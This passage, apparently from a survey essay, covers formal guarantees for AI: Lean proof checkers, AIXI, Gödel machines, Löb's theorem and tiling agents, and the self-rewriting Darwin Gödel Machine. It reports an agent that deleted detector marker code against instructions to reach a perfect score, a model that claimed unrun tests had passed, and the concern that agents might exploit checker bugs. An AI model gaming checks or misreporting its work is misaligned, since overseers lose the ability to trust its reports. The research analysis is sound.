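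But the case also shows why two checkers offer less protection than multiplying their probabilities of failure suggests. Accidental faults in separate programs rarely coincide, but a person or an AI system trying to get past both checkers will search for a proof that both wrongly accept.

This became a serious concern in 2026. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding bugs, and that people wondered whether an agent told to prove a theorem might look for a bug in the checker instead. He had not seen any agent do this unless asked to. But three days before Kumar published his disproof, Lean (2026) had fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol's help.

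Breitner's answer was con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote under his close supervision. Claude also proved that every set of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche can never accept a contradiction. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that con-leche can check Lean's entire mathematical library in about 100 seconds. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians used con-leche to check it.

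Even this proof has assumptions. Lean's official kernel checked it, so a bug in the kernel could in principle have let a mistake through. A fault in the compiler that turns con-leche into machine code could also make the program run incorrectly, so Breitner produced a second version in another programming language.

The proof also assumes that set theory is free of contradictions. Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so some such assumption is unavoidable. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) explains that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if the usual axioms of set theory are consistent together with an extra axiom, which says that there are infinitely many sets of a certain enormous size. Few mathematicians expect a contradiction in these axioms, though nobody can rule one out without assuming something at least as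 strong.

Hardware faults are a smaller worry here than they were for seL4. An operating system kernel has to work correctly every time on every machine, so one corrupted bit can do damage. A proof needs only one sound check, and people can repeat it on other computers. If a random fault had a one in a million chance of producing a false approval, two separate machines would both produce one about once in a trillion times. Repeating the check would not expose a bug in the checker itself, which would give the same wrong answer on every machine.

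### What the formal statement says

A perfect checker can still approve a proof of the wrong theorem. The challenge in the Navier–Stokes problem is to make the flow break down under a smooth force. If someone carelessly defined "force" in a way that allowed an infinite one, the fluid's speed could become infinite for a trivial reason. Lean would accept the proof, but the result would be worthless. A commenter on Computational Complexity thought a Lean proof was more likely to fail because of a badly coded statement than because of a bug in Lean.

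*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that OpenAI's Lean proof doesn't correspond to the proof OpenAI published in ordinary mathematical language. The paper also proves that faithfully translating mathematical prose into a formal language is, in general, harder than the halting problem, because prose is ambiguous.

Their criticism applies mainly to the written proof. They distinguish between translating a whole text faithfully and finding some formal proof of a theorem whose statement is already correct. If the Lean statement matches the official problem, the theorem is true, even if the written argument has a gap or takes another route. The mismatch matters more to people who want to learn why the theorem is true. The result about translation, like Rice's theorem, is about a method that must work in every case, so a specialist can still examine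 one statement and its definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof.

However, someone has to do that work. Xena recommends specific tests before anyone relies on AI-generated Lean code, and reported in November that nobody had applied them systematically to many of OpenAI's papers. Cohn's swapped names in VIPER's description had also shown that this work is needed.

For Navier–Stokes, at least, mathematicians had agreed on precisely what would count as a solution long before the agents started work. The official problem lists four statements, and proving any one of them would settle it. OpenAI's proof establishes two of them.

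### Certainty about the output

These results are a good answer to Lee's claim that engineers must choose between certainty and intelligence. The agents learned, explored and made mistakes, and nobody had a guarantee about any of them, but the theorem they produced is about as certain as mathematics gets. Allowing machines to make mistakes, as Turing's fair play requires, does very little harm when a checker can reject wrong answers.

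Fetzer could still say that "Lean accepted this proof" is a report about what a physical machine did, which we know only from experience. That is true, but a mathematician's belief that she has followed a long argument also depends on a physical brain, which can err, as Kempe's readers did. By Fetzer's standard, nobody has ever been certain of a long proof. Barwise's "next best thing", a justified true belief, describes the situation better.

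However, the certainty applies only to the theorem, not to the system that found it. The Navier–Stokes proof establishes nothing about what the 10,000 agents might have done with their internet archive and their ability to run code. OpenAI relied on monitoring and isolation to keep them under control.

Checking outputs also works only when a formal statement captures what people want. Some software meets this condition. Con-leche, a program written by an AI system, has a purely mathematical specification, so a proof can cover nearly everything its users care about. Some researchers want powerful AI systems to supply a safety proof with each plan they propose. For a driverless taxi, such a proof would have to assume a model of the street. Lean could confirm in seconds that the plan was safe in the model, but it could not check whether the model had left out someone lying under the car.

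## AIXI, an ideal agent that cannot be built

Mathematicians have also proved theorems about intelligent agents themselves. The best known concern AIXI, a mathematical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI starts with no specific knowledge of its surroundings and learns to act in any world that a computer program could simulate. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) says there are strong arguments that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". Nobody can build it, because no program can finish the calculation that defines it. The theorems about AIXI are therefore useful to engineers only if they are nearly true of agents that people can build.

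### Predicting with every program at once

AIXI's beliefs come from a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Suppose a device prints a sequence of 0s and 1s, and we want to predict the next bit. Solomonoff's method treats every computer program as a hypothesis about the device. A program *L* bits long gets the weight 2^(−*L*), which is the probability of producing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. A 10-bit program therefore has 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one. This is a mathematical version of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations. After the device prints each bit, we discard every program that would have printed a different one.

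Suppose the true program has *L* bits, and we always bet on the next bit that has more weight behind it. Then we lose at most *L* bets, however long the sequence runs. Each wrong bet eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, which starts at no more than 1 and never falls below 2^(−*L*), because we never discard the true program.

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Hutter fixes the language by choosing a reference machine, a simple model computer that can run any program. If we choose a different machine that needs a 500-bit translator to run programs written for the first, the true program gets at most 500 bits longer, so we lose at most 500 more bets. For this kind of error, the theorem meets Duhem's condition, since a known change in the premise causes a known and limited change in the conclusion.

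### From prediction to action

AIXI works in cycles. In cycle *k* it takes an action *a_k*, and the environment returns an observation *o_k* and a reward *r_k*, which is a number. The goal is to collect as much reward as possible by some final cycle *m*. The hypotheses are now programs that read the agent's actions and output observations and rewards. AIXI chooses its action by this formula:

```
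a_k = argmax Σ  ...  max  Σ   (r_k + ... + r_m) × W
       a_k  o_k,r_k  a_m  o_m,r_m

W = the sum of 2^(−length of q) over every program q that
    responds to actions a_1 ... a_m with o_1 r_1 ... o_m r_m
```

It is easiest to read from right to left:

- *W* is the weight of one complete history, made up of what has already happened and one possible future.
- The bracket is the total reward in that future.
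- The last Σ adds up the results for every response the environment could give to the final action, and the "max" before it picks the best final action.
- The same two steps repeat for each earlier cycle, back to the present. "Argmax" means the action that gives the highest total.

Suppose AIXI faces two buttons, and only two programs, one 10 bits long and the other 12, fit everything it has seen. The left button always gives a reward of 0.5 under both programs. The right button always gives 0.2 under the 10-bit program and 1 under the 12-bit program. The shorter program has four times the weight of the longer one, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2.

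With one press left, the right button is worth 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.36 on average, less than the left button's 0.5, so AIXI presses left. With three presses left, pressing left every time earns 1.5. If AIXI tries the right button first, it earns 3 in the lucky case. In the unlucky case it goes back to the left button and earns 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.2. The average is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1.2 = 1.56, so AIXI tries the right button first. The formula already includes the value of information, so Hutter did not have to add a rule about curiosity.

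### In what sense AIXI is the best

Hutter and Shane Legg, later a founder of DeepMind, used the same weights to define a measure of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They took intelligence to mean the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent π gets the score:

```
Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)
       μ
```

Here μ ranges over all computable environments, *K*(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ, and *V*(π, μ) is agent π's expected reward in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. No program can calculate the score exactly, so *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) looks for a practical substitute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

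AIXI has the highest possible score because Hutter defined it to maximise this kind of sum. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter and Legg co-wrote, explains that AIXI is optimal in precisely this sense. Other agents earn more in particular environments, but none earns more on the weighted average. AIXI's optimality therefore doesn't guarantee that it would do best on our planet, which is one particular environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because it would have to learn about roads from scratch.

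Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter showed that every agent is Pareto optimal, including one that does nothing. If a rival ever acts differently from a given agent, there is an environment that leads both to the point where they first differ, then gives the agent a reward of 1 forever and the rival 0 forever. The rival does worse in that environment, so it can't do at least as well in every one.

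### An unlucky reference machine

Leike and Hutter's other results are more damaging. For any computable way of behaving, such as always pressing the left button, they described a "hell" environment that enforces it. This environment behaves as AIXI would ordinarily predict as long as the agent presses left, but once the agent presses any other button, it gives no reward ever again.

On a suitable reference machine, the program for hell is so short that AIXI initially assigns hell a probability of 99%. Pressing left never changes this probability, because both hypotheses predict the same results for that action. Any other action has an expected value of at most about 0.01. The left button gives a reward of 0.5, so AIXI will press it forever, even if the right button would have given 1 every time.

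The bad machine needs only about 7 extra bits to run programs written for the ordinary one, so a predictor that used it would lose at most about 7 extra bets. AIXI may never recover from using it, because an agent's beliefs affect which evidence it collects, whereas a predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicts. Duhem's condition therefore holds for Solomonoff's predictions but fails for AIXI's actions.

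The intelligence score has the same weakness. Some choices of machine give AIXI nearly the lowest possible score, and others give nearly the highest to an agent that does nothing. Leike and Hutter regard such machines as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. They conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory of intelligence" because it depends on the machine. Extra exploration can correct a bad starting belief, but an agent that tries everything will also try things it has good reason to think are disastrous.

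### Versions that fit on a computer

Hutter designed AIXI*tl* to avoid an infinite calculation. It considers only programs of at most *l* bits that compute for at most *t* steps per cycle. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of its own future reward. Before the first cycle, AIXI*tl* checks every possible proof up to a certain length and keeps only the programs for which it finds a proof that their estimates are never too high. In each cycle, it runs all the remaining programs and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate.

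Hutter proved that no program within these limits can beat AIXI*tl*. To beat it, a program must output a higher figure and have a short enough proof that the figure is never too high. A program that performs well without such a proof doesn't count, which probably rules out every large neural network. The running time per cycle is about *t* × 2^*l*. For programs of 1,000 bits, or about 125 typed characters, 2^*l* is roughly 10³⁰¹. AIXI*tl* is therefore computable, but nobody could run it with limits large enough to be interesting.

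Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010) introduced the first practical version, MC-AIXI, in *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*. MC-AIXI replaces the set of all programs with models that predict from a limited stretch of recent history, and it samples possible futures at random instead of adding up all of them. They reported encouraging results in several environments that the agent did not know in advance and could only partly observe. MC-AIXI keeps the structure of Hutter's formula but loses the guarantee for every computable world, because its models can't represent a pattern that depends on the distant past.

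Genewein and colleagues compare Hutter's theory to thermodynamics, which does not immediately provide a recipe for building an engine. They think training a huge model to predict text can be seen as approximating Solomonoff's method, which would partly explain why such training works so well. But they acknowledge that Hutter's theory has not been the main source of progress in AI.

### An agent inside its own world

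Besides assuming unlimited computation, AIXI idealises the agent and its environment as separate machines that exchange messages, each with a memory that the other cannot access. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is simulating her.

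A real agent runs on hardware that people and objects can damage or alter. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described the resulting problems in *Embedded Agency* (2019). An embedded agent is smaller than the world that contains it, so it cannot hold a complete model of that world. It may also have to reason about copies of itself, or about what it will do after someone modifies it. AIXI has no hypothesis in which a blow to its computer changes how it chooses actions.

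Hutter noted in 2003 that a robot may work perfectly until its battery is nearly empty and then stop for good, which leaves it too little time to learn about recharging. He concluded that such a robot needs some built-in abilities and can't start from scratch as AIXI does.

AIXI also faces a logical difficulty, because it considers only computable environments but is not itself computable. If two AIXIs interacted, each would therefore face an environment outside its hypotheses, and the theorems about learning would not apply. Game theorists say that an agent's beliefs contain a "grain of truth" if they give some probability to what is true.

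Researchers at MIRI found a way around this in 2015 with reflective oracles. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will output, including programs that consult the same device. Such an oracle is possible despite Turing's halting argument because it answers at random when a program does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If it answers "1" half the time, the program also outputs 1 half the time, and no contradiction arises.

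In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and two colleagues used these oracles to build agents with consistent beliefs about each other and themselves. "Limit-computable" means a program can print a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, although nobody can generally tell when it has settled.

Wyeth and Hutter also tried a more direct fix, in which AIXI predicts its own actions along with everything else. They proved that such a predictor can fail to learn even a world that just repeats each action back to the agent. The failure requires a sequence of actions that no program could generate, so it might never occur in practice. Kusum (2026) proved in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that a predictor with a reflective oracle learns rules of this kind, even when the rest of the sequence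 follows no computable pattern.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) presents the most ambitious embedded version. Its agents form beliefs about whole universes that include the agents themselves. Suppose two identical copies of such an agent must each choose whether to cooperate with the other or betray it. Each gains by betrayal whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Each copy can justify cooperating because it treats its own choice as evidence of what the other will choose.

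However, the choice of reference machine still matters. Meulemans and colleagues adapted Leike and Hutter's construction to show that an agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead may never settle on the action that is best according to its own beliefs, even if those beliefs contain a grain of truth. Work on embedding has so far solved the logical problem of self-reference better than the physical problem. Wyeth and Hutter call reflective AIXI excellent, but consider its need for unlimited computing power a serious limitation.

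### Whether the ideal is the right one

The AI researcher Pei Wang, who defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, would object to that idealisation first. AIXI has to act with insufficient knowledge but always has enough resources, so by Wang's definition its theory leaves out much of what makes intelligence necessary.

One of Hutter's examples supports Wang. Suppose AIXI has to read a message encrypted with RSA, a common method whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Hutter counts the task as easy because the rule for decrypting the message is short. For any real codebreaker, the whole difficulty is the computing time, which the theory ignores. Hutter left it out deliberately because he wanted to study how much an agent can learn from limited data. As a result, a task can be easy for AIXI but impossible for any agent that people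 could build.

In a 2018 blog post, "Realism about rationality", the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo raised a broader doubt when he questioned whether any simple and powerful theory of intelligence exists. Physicists can define momentum exactly, but an animal's evolutionary fitness depends on many details of its body and surroundings, and Ngo suspected that intelligence is more like fitness. He did not count AIXI as a counterexample, for the same reason that he would not call physics a simple theory of biology. AIXI's dependence on a reference machine fits his view, although the failure of one formula doesn't show that every formula will fail.

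Defenders of the approach reply that it helps to solve a problem first under the assumption of unlimited computing power, and they cite chess. In "Programming a Computer for Playing Chess" (1950), Claude Shannon explained that a machine could in principle play perfectly by examining every continuation to the end of the game. He estimated that a computer checking one continuation every millionth of a second would need more than 10⁹⁰ years for its first move. He then proposed looking only a few moves ahead and estimating the value of the positions reached. Strong chess programs later used the same basic plan.

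Hutter points out that with unlimited computing power, perfect chess becomes trivial but driving a car does not, because nobody has said exactly what the problem of driving is. AIXI is his proposal for stating such problems. This is a good defence of AIXI as a definition, and MC-AIXI shows that the definition can guide a design. It is a weaker defence of the guarantees, because even AIXI's ideal behaviour depends on an arbitrary choice of universal Turing machine, whereas the rules of chess determine the best move and programmers can test an approximation by letting it play.

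### Guarantees that begin at an unknown time

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant and four colleagues, removed the assumption of unlimited computation. Under that assumption, AIXI never has to guess what a calculation will produce, as people often must. A logical inductor is a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them every day while it searches for proofs.

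Its definition treats the probabilities as prices. If a statement has a probability of 0.3, traders can pay 0.3 for a ticket that will be worth 1 if the statement is true. The prices must prevent any efficient trading program from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the prices kept failing to reflect a pattern that a fast program could find, some trader could profit from it without limit. Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that a computable procedure can set such prices, and that the prices converge over time and become consistent with one another.

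So there can be strong theorems about reasoners with finite computing power, but this one applies only in the limit. The procedure would still satisfy the definition if its prices on the first million days were replaced with random numbers. Duhem asked for the size of the error, but the theorem doesn't give it for any particular day.

The newest result about a relative of AIXI has the same limitation. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes AIQI, an agent with no model of the world. It learns to predict how much reward will follow each action, usually picks the action with the highest prediction, and occasionally acts at random. If its beliefs contain a grain of truth, designers can choose any tolerance, and its expected reward will eventually stay within that tolerance of the best possible. AIXI has no such guarantee, because it can stop exploring too early.

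Even rare random actions are a drawback. If the tolerance is a tenth of the maximum reward and the agent values each step 1% less than the one before, Kim and Lee's theorem allows at most one random action in 10,000. At that limit, a taxi that chose ten actions a second would do something random about every 17 minutes.

Kim and Lee's theorem gives no time by which the good behaviour must begin. It also compares the agent with the best that anyone could do from its current situation, however it got there. A taxi that has driven off a cliff meets this standard, because no driver could do better from the bottom. Leike and Hutter had warned of the same problem with a weaker guarantee, which an agent can satisfy by falling into a trap.

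## The Gödel machine, which changes itself only after a proof

Lee's strongest point against guarantees for learning machines was that a proof about last month's software may not apply to today's. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had already designed a machine that would avoid this problem. His *Gödel Machines* (2003) described a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite serves its goal better than carrying on unchanged. Unlike AIXI*tl*, which also searches for proofs, a Gödel machine can improve the program that does the searching.

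The machine starts with two programs that share the computer's time. One is a problem solver, which deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program. The other is a proof searcher, which reasons from several kinds of axiom:

- Hardware axioms state how each instruction changes the computer's memory. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the counter that holds the address of the next instruction goes up by one at each step unless the program jumps elsewhere.
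- Initial-state axioms give the machine's own code. This isn't circular, because a program can contain instructions for printing itself.
- Environment axioms limit how the world can respond to what the machine does.
- Reward and utility axioms give the value of each event and define the goal, such as the highest expected total reward over the machine's life.
- The standard axioms of arithmetic and probability let the searcher calculate with all of these.

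The searcher can add a line to a proof only by copying an axiom, applying a rule of logic to earlier lines, or recording what is in the computer's memory at that moment.

### One self-change

Schmidhuber suggests a simple world in which the best policy is to press a lever over and over. Suppose each press takes one step and earns a reward of 1, and the machine will run for a million steps. Its problem solver is AIXI*tl*, which earns nothing during a set-up phase that would outlast the machine. The proof searcher could then make the following change:

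1. It writes a replacement program that presses the lever for ever and takes 100 steps to load.
2. It works out from the axioms what happens if the machine switches to this program at step 400,000. Loading takes up 100 of the remaining 600,000 steps, so the machine earns 599,900.
3. It works out what happens if the machine does not switch at that step. The old code would go on searching and might find another replacement. Suppose the machine's code implies that this would take at least 1,000 more steps. No program can earn more than 1 per step, so waiting is worth at most 599,000.
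4. It concludes that switching at step 400,000 is worth more than leaving the code alone. Schmidhuber calls a statement of this form a target theorem.
5. A checking routine confirms that the proof ends in a target theorem and that step 400,000 has not yet passed. It waits for that step and hands control to the new program, which can overwrite everything else.

Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem generalises the third step. If the goal can be written as a formal utility function and the axioms are consistent, any change the machine makes is worth more than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative. The value of not switching includes every replacement the searcher might find later. If one of those were worth waiting for, the machine could not prove the target theorem for the current replacement.

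The theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find an improvement. The machine has to ignore any change whose value it can't prove, and by Gödel's and Rice's theorems there can be such changes. Schmidhuber answers that humans can't do much about those either. But people adopt improvements without proof all the time, usually by trying them out.

The search is also extremely slow. The first searcher runs every short program that might generate a proof and gives the shorter ones more time. If the program that would find the proof is 20 instructions long, in a language with 64 different instructions, the searcher can take about 64²⁰ (roughly 10³⁶) times as long as that program alone. The machine may rewrite its searcher to reduce this factor, but it must first find a proof using the original searcher.

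### Where experience comes in

The proof in the example depends on the axiom that the lever always gives a reward. No proof can establish that axiom, because it is a claim about the world. If the lever breaks at step 500,000, a machine that has deleted its searcher will keep pressing it without reward for the second half of its lifetime. Consistent axioms would not prevent this, because they can still be false.

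Some errors are harmless. If every press yields 0.9 instead of 1, both sides of the comparison shrink by a tenth and switching is still better, so Duhem's condition holds for that error.

A machine that kept its searcher could fail more badly than one that deleted it. When the lever breaks, the searcher can record as a theorem that the last press gave no reward, which contradicts an axiom that it gave a reward of 1. From that contradiction, the searcher could prove a target theorem for any rewrite. The machine's proofs would then be worthless, which is worse than the failure to learn that Lee expected certainty to cause.

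Schmidhuber's remedy is to use probabilities below 1, so that a surprising observation does not contradict the axioms. He thinks a realistic machine should treat its own hardware the same way, because all physical hardware makes errors. He accepts that for such a machine "there is no such thing as a certain theorem". People would still have to get the probabilities from experience.

### Why a machine has trouble trusting its successor

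The machine with the lever did not have to rely on anything it would do later, because no later program could do better. Few useful changes are so simple. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worthwhile. But a faster searcher is worth having only if the changes it finds will be improvements, so the machine needs some justification for relying on its later proofs.

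In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a theorem that makes such a reason hard to find. Let *T* be a formal system that includes arithmetic, and let φ be any statement. If *T* proves "if *T* proves φ, then φ is true", then *T* also proves φ itself. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes that a proof system can show that its proof of a statement would be reliable only when it can already prove that statement.

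The argument uses a sentence *L* that means "if *T* proves *L*, then φ". Gödel's methods make it possible to write such a sentence. Assuming that *T* trusts itself about φ, it can reason like this:

1. Suppose *T* proves *L*.
2. Then *T* also proves that it proves *L*, because it can check its own proofs.
3. Putting these together, *T* proves φ.
4. Since *T* trusts itself about φ, φ is true.
5. So if *T* proves *L*, then φ. But this is exactly what *L* says, so *T* has now proved *L*.
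6. *T* can check that proof too, and φ follows.

If φ is "0 = 1", a system that trusted itself about φ would prove that 0 = 1. So a consistent system can't assert, for every statement, that the statement is true if the system proves it. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the same reasoning makes several standard logics of knowledge and belief inconsistent when they describe agents that can think about their own thinking.

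Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied what this means for an agent that builds its own successor. They wanted each agent to approve a successor much like itself, with the same goals, so that the pattern would repeat like tiles on a floor. The water tank example shows the difficulty. Suppose an agent controls the pump and takes an action only after proving in *T* that the level will not exceed 100 litres. It can hand over control to a copy of itself that follows the same rule on a faster computer.

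The old agent can't work out every decision its successor will make, because the faster computer is meant to work out more than the old one can. It needs a general argument, such as "my successor will act only if *T* proves the action is safe, so the action will be safe". That conclusion follows only if whatever *T* proves about safety is true, and *T* can't prove that, so the agent has to turn down a successor that is exactly as careful as itself.

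If the successor were the simple four-line program, the old agent could prove it safe directly from its code. The difficulty arises only with successors that decide by proof and are too capable for anyone to predict, but a self-improving machine would have most reason to build those.

One way around this is to give each successor a weaker system. Let *T*₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let *T*₁ be *T*₀ plus the assumption that whatever *T*₀ proves is true, let *T*₂ add the same assumption about *T*₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in *T*₅ can trust a successor that reasons in *T*₄. But each generation can prove less than the one before, and after five replacements the agent can't approve another.

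*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the successor think but not act, or limiting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. If the successor provides complete proofs, the old agent can check each one, as Lean does, without having to trust the successor. But then the old agent has to stay and approve every action.

Too much trust in a successor causes a different problem. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, at any time. If it is sure that its successor will press it, it can leave the job to the successor, which can leave it to the next one, and so on, so that no agent ever presses the button. *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* calls this the procrastination paradox. In the model it studies, simple approaches either run into this paradox or fail to justify rewrites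 that are obviously safe.

More recent work no longer bases decisions on proof. Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) looks for conditions under which such agents would not want to change themselves. Its simplest theorem is about an agent that chooses a plan for its whole life at once. If a plan's success depends only on outward behaviour, then for any plan that includes self-modification, another plan produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never needs to modify itself.

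Demski and his colleagues find this unsatisfying, because no powerful agent could settle all its decisions in one calculation. An agent that decides one step at a time can fail to coordinate with itself. For example, an agent must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory wiped in between, and it gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red this time too, and it would gain by rewriting itself. The theorem for such agents has to assume that these cases never occur, which the paper calls "a bold and unjustifiable assumption".

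### Testing in place of proof

According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), nobody had a feasible version of Schmidhuber's machine until language models could write code. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) then built a system that rewrites itself but uses tests instead of a proof.

The system starts with one coding agent. The agent consists of a language model and a small Python program that gives the model instructions and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. The language model never changes, so only the Python program can improve. In each round:

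1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A second language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes the change in a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts a few dozen programming tasks, and more if it does well.
5. If the new agent still runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

The last step doesn't require a better score. High scores raise an agent's chance of becoming a parent, but so does having few offspring, according to this weight:

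```
weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + offspring)
```

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four working offspring gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves 30% and has none gets 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to build on the weaker agent. This gives changes that look unpromising time to lead to better agents. Two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software problems described earlier, scored lower than their parents.

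After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and from 14% to 38% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. Zhang and colleagues also tried versions with a part removed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
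| The starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, builds only on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The fourth version could not use what it learned to get better at changing itself, but it still achieved nearly two thirds of the gain on SWE-bench. Self-improvement in the strict sense accounts for the rest.

The Polyglot score of 38% comes from the same 50 tasks that the system used to compare agents. On the full benchmark, the best agent scored 30.7%, up from 14.2%. Choosing the top scorer from dozens of agents on a short test favours agents that got lucky, which probably explains part of the gap between 38% and 30.7%.

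Many of the improvements were sensible, such as replacing a single passage instead of overwriting a whole file, or making several attempts and choosing the best. When the researchers put a newer language model into the best SWE-bench agent, it scored 59.5%, compared with 19% for the starting agent with the same model. But with two other models, the best Polyglot agent barely outscored the starting agent, with 33.3% compared to 32.0% on one model and 36.8% compared to 35.6% on the other.

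### A perfect score without a solution

Zhang and colleagues also gave the system a different goal, to produce agents that don't make up the results of commands. With very long inputs, the language model sometimes wrote out a command and its supposed results as plain text without running anything. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had not run any.

To detect invented results, the researchers had the agent's program print special markers whenever the model really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool instead of using one. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 without cheating, partly by removing invented results from the text. Another scored 2 after two changes. It had removed the code that printed the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the detector found nothing. The agent did this even though the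 researchers had hidden the detector from the agents, and they saw more cheating when they did not hide it.

A proof would not have prevented this. If a Gödel machine's utility function were that score, the machine could correctly prove that deleting the markers raises its utility. Schmidhuber's design does stop a machine from swapping its goal for an easier one, because the machine must evaluate the swap by its present goal, but the design can't fix a badly written goal.

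### Later systems

Another difficulty with the tests is that an agent that is good at programming may not be good at producing better agents. Zhang and colleagues assumed that the two abilities go together, but Wang, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that they sometimes don't. Their system judges an agent by its clade, a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes this as an approximation to the Gödel machine's ideal. The Gödel machine's target theorem also covers everything a change will lead to, but the new system estimates this from results.

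The Darwin Gödel Machine has fixed rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive, but other systems let an agent edit more of itself. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* reports that a 2026 system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure by which it modifies itself. Another system, Live-SWE-Agent, rewrites its own tools while working on a task.

### Was proof impossible, too expensive or unnecessary?

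Zhang and colleagues write that without restrictive assumptions it is impossible in practice to prove that a change to an AI system will help. A tool for running tests, for example, may help one language model and confuse another. They were stopped by a lack of axioms rather than by Löb's theorem. A proof would have needed axioms about how a language model uses a new tool and which tasks people will give it.

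The model's behaviour on a single task can be calculated, usually most quickly by running the model. Schmidhuber allowed for this by letting his machine record a program's output as a theorem. But inferring from 60 tasks how the model will behave on the next thousand requires an assumption about the world, which a Gödel machine would need as an axiom. A proof would therefore have moved the uncertainty into the axioms without removing it.

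Searching for proofs would also have been far more expensive. One run on SWE-bench took two weeks and cost about $22,000, which is a lot for an experiment but tiny compared with the cost of a search that multiplies the work by 10³⁶.

Proof was also unnecessary for this purpose. Nearly half of the new agents on SWE-bench could no longer edit code properly, and the system discarded them. The agents ran in isolation, under time limits, and the archive kept their working ancestors, so a bad change cost at most a few hundred dollars in testing.

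Schmidhuber had pointed out that an agent with only one life can't find out what a lifelong policy is worth by trying it, because the trial would use up that life. The same problem applies to any change that people can't undo, such as one that lets a system escape its isolation.

Zhang and colleagues suggest keeping one part of a self-improving system unmodifiable, so that it can evaluate the rest and halt it. Engineers might be able to prove something about that part without predicting which changes make a better programmer, much as the safety proof for a driverless car can cover the switch and leave out the learned driver. In the experiment, the code that printed the markers was inside the program that the agents could rewrite. Putting that code where the agents couldn't change it would have blocked that particular trick.

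## Neural networks verified for aircraft collision avoidance

Proofs about a learned program are easier when the program is small and has stopped learning. A prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, uses 45 small neural networks that engineers train in advance and then leave unchanged. Researchers have been proving theorems about these networks since 2017.

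### From a table to 45 networks

Large airliners carry a collision warning system called TCAS. Its designated successor, ACAS X, looks up its advice in a large table that engineers calculate in advance. The version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, uses seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It then gives one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", which means that no turn is needed, or a weak turn (1.5 degrees a second) or strong turn (3 degrees a second) to the left or right.

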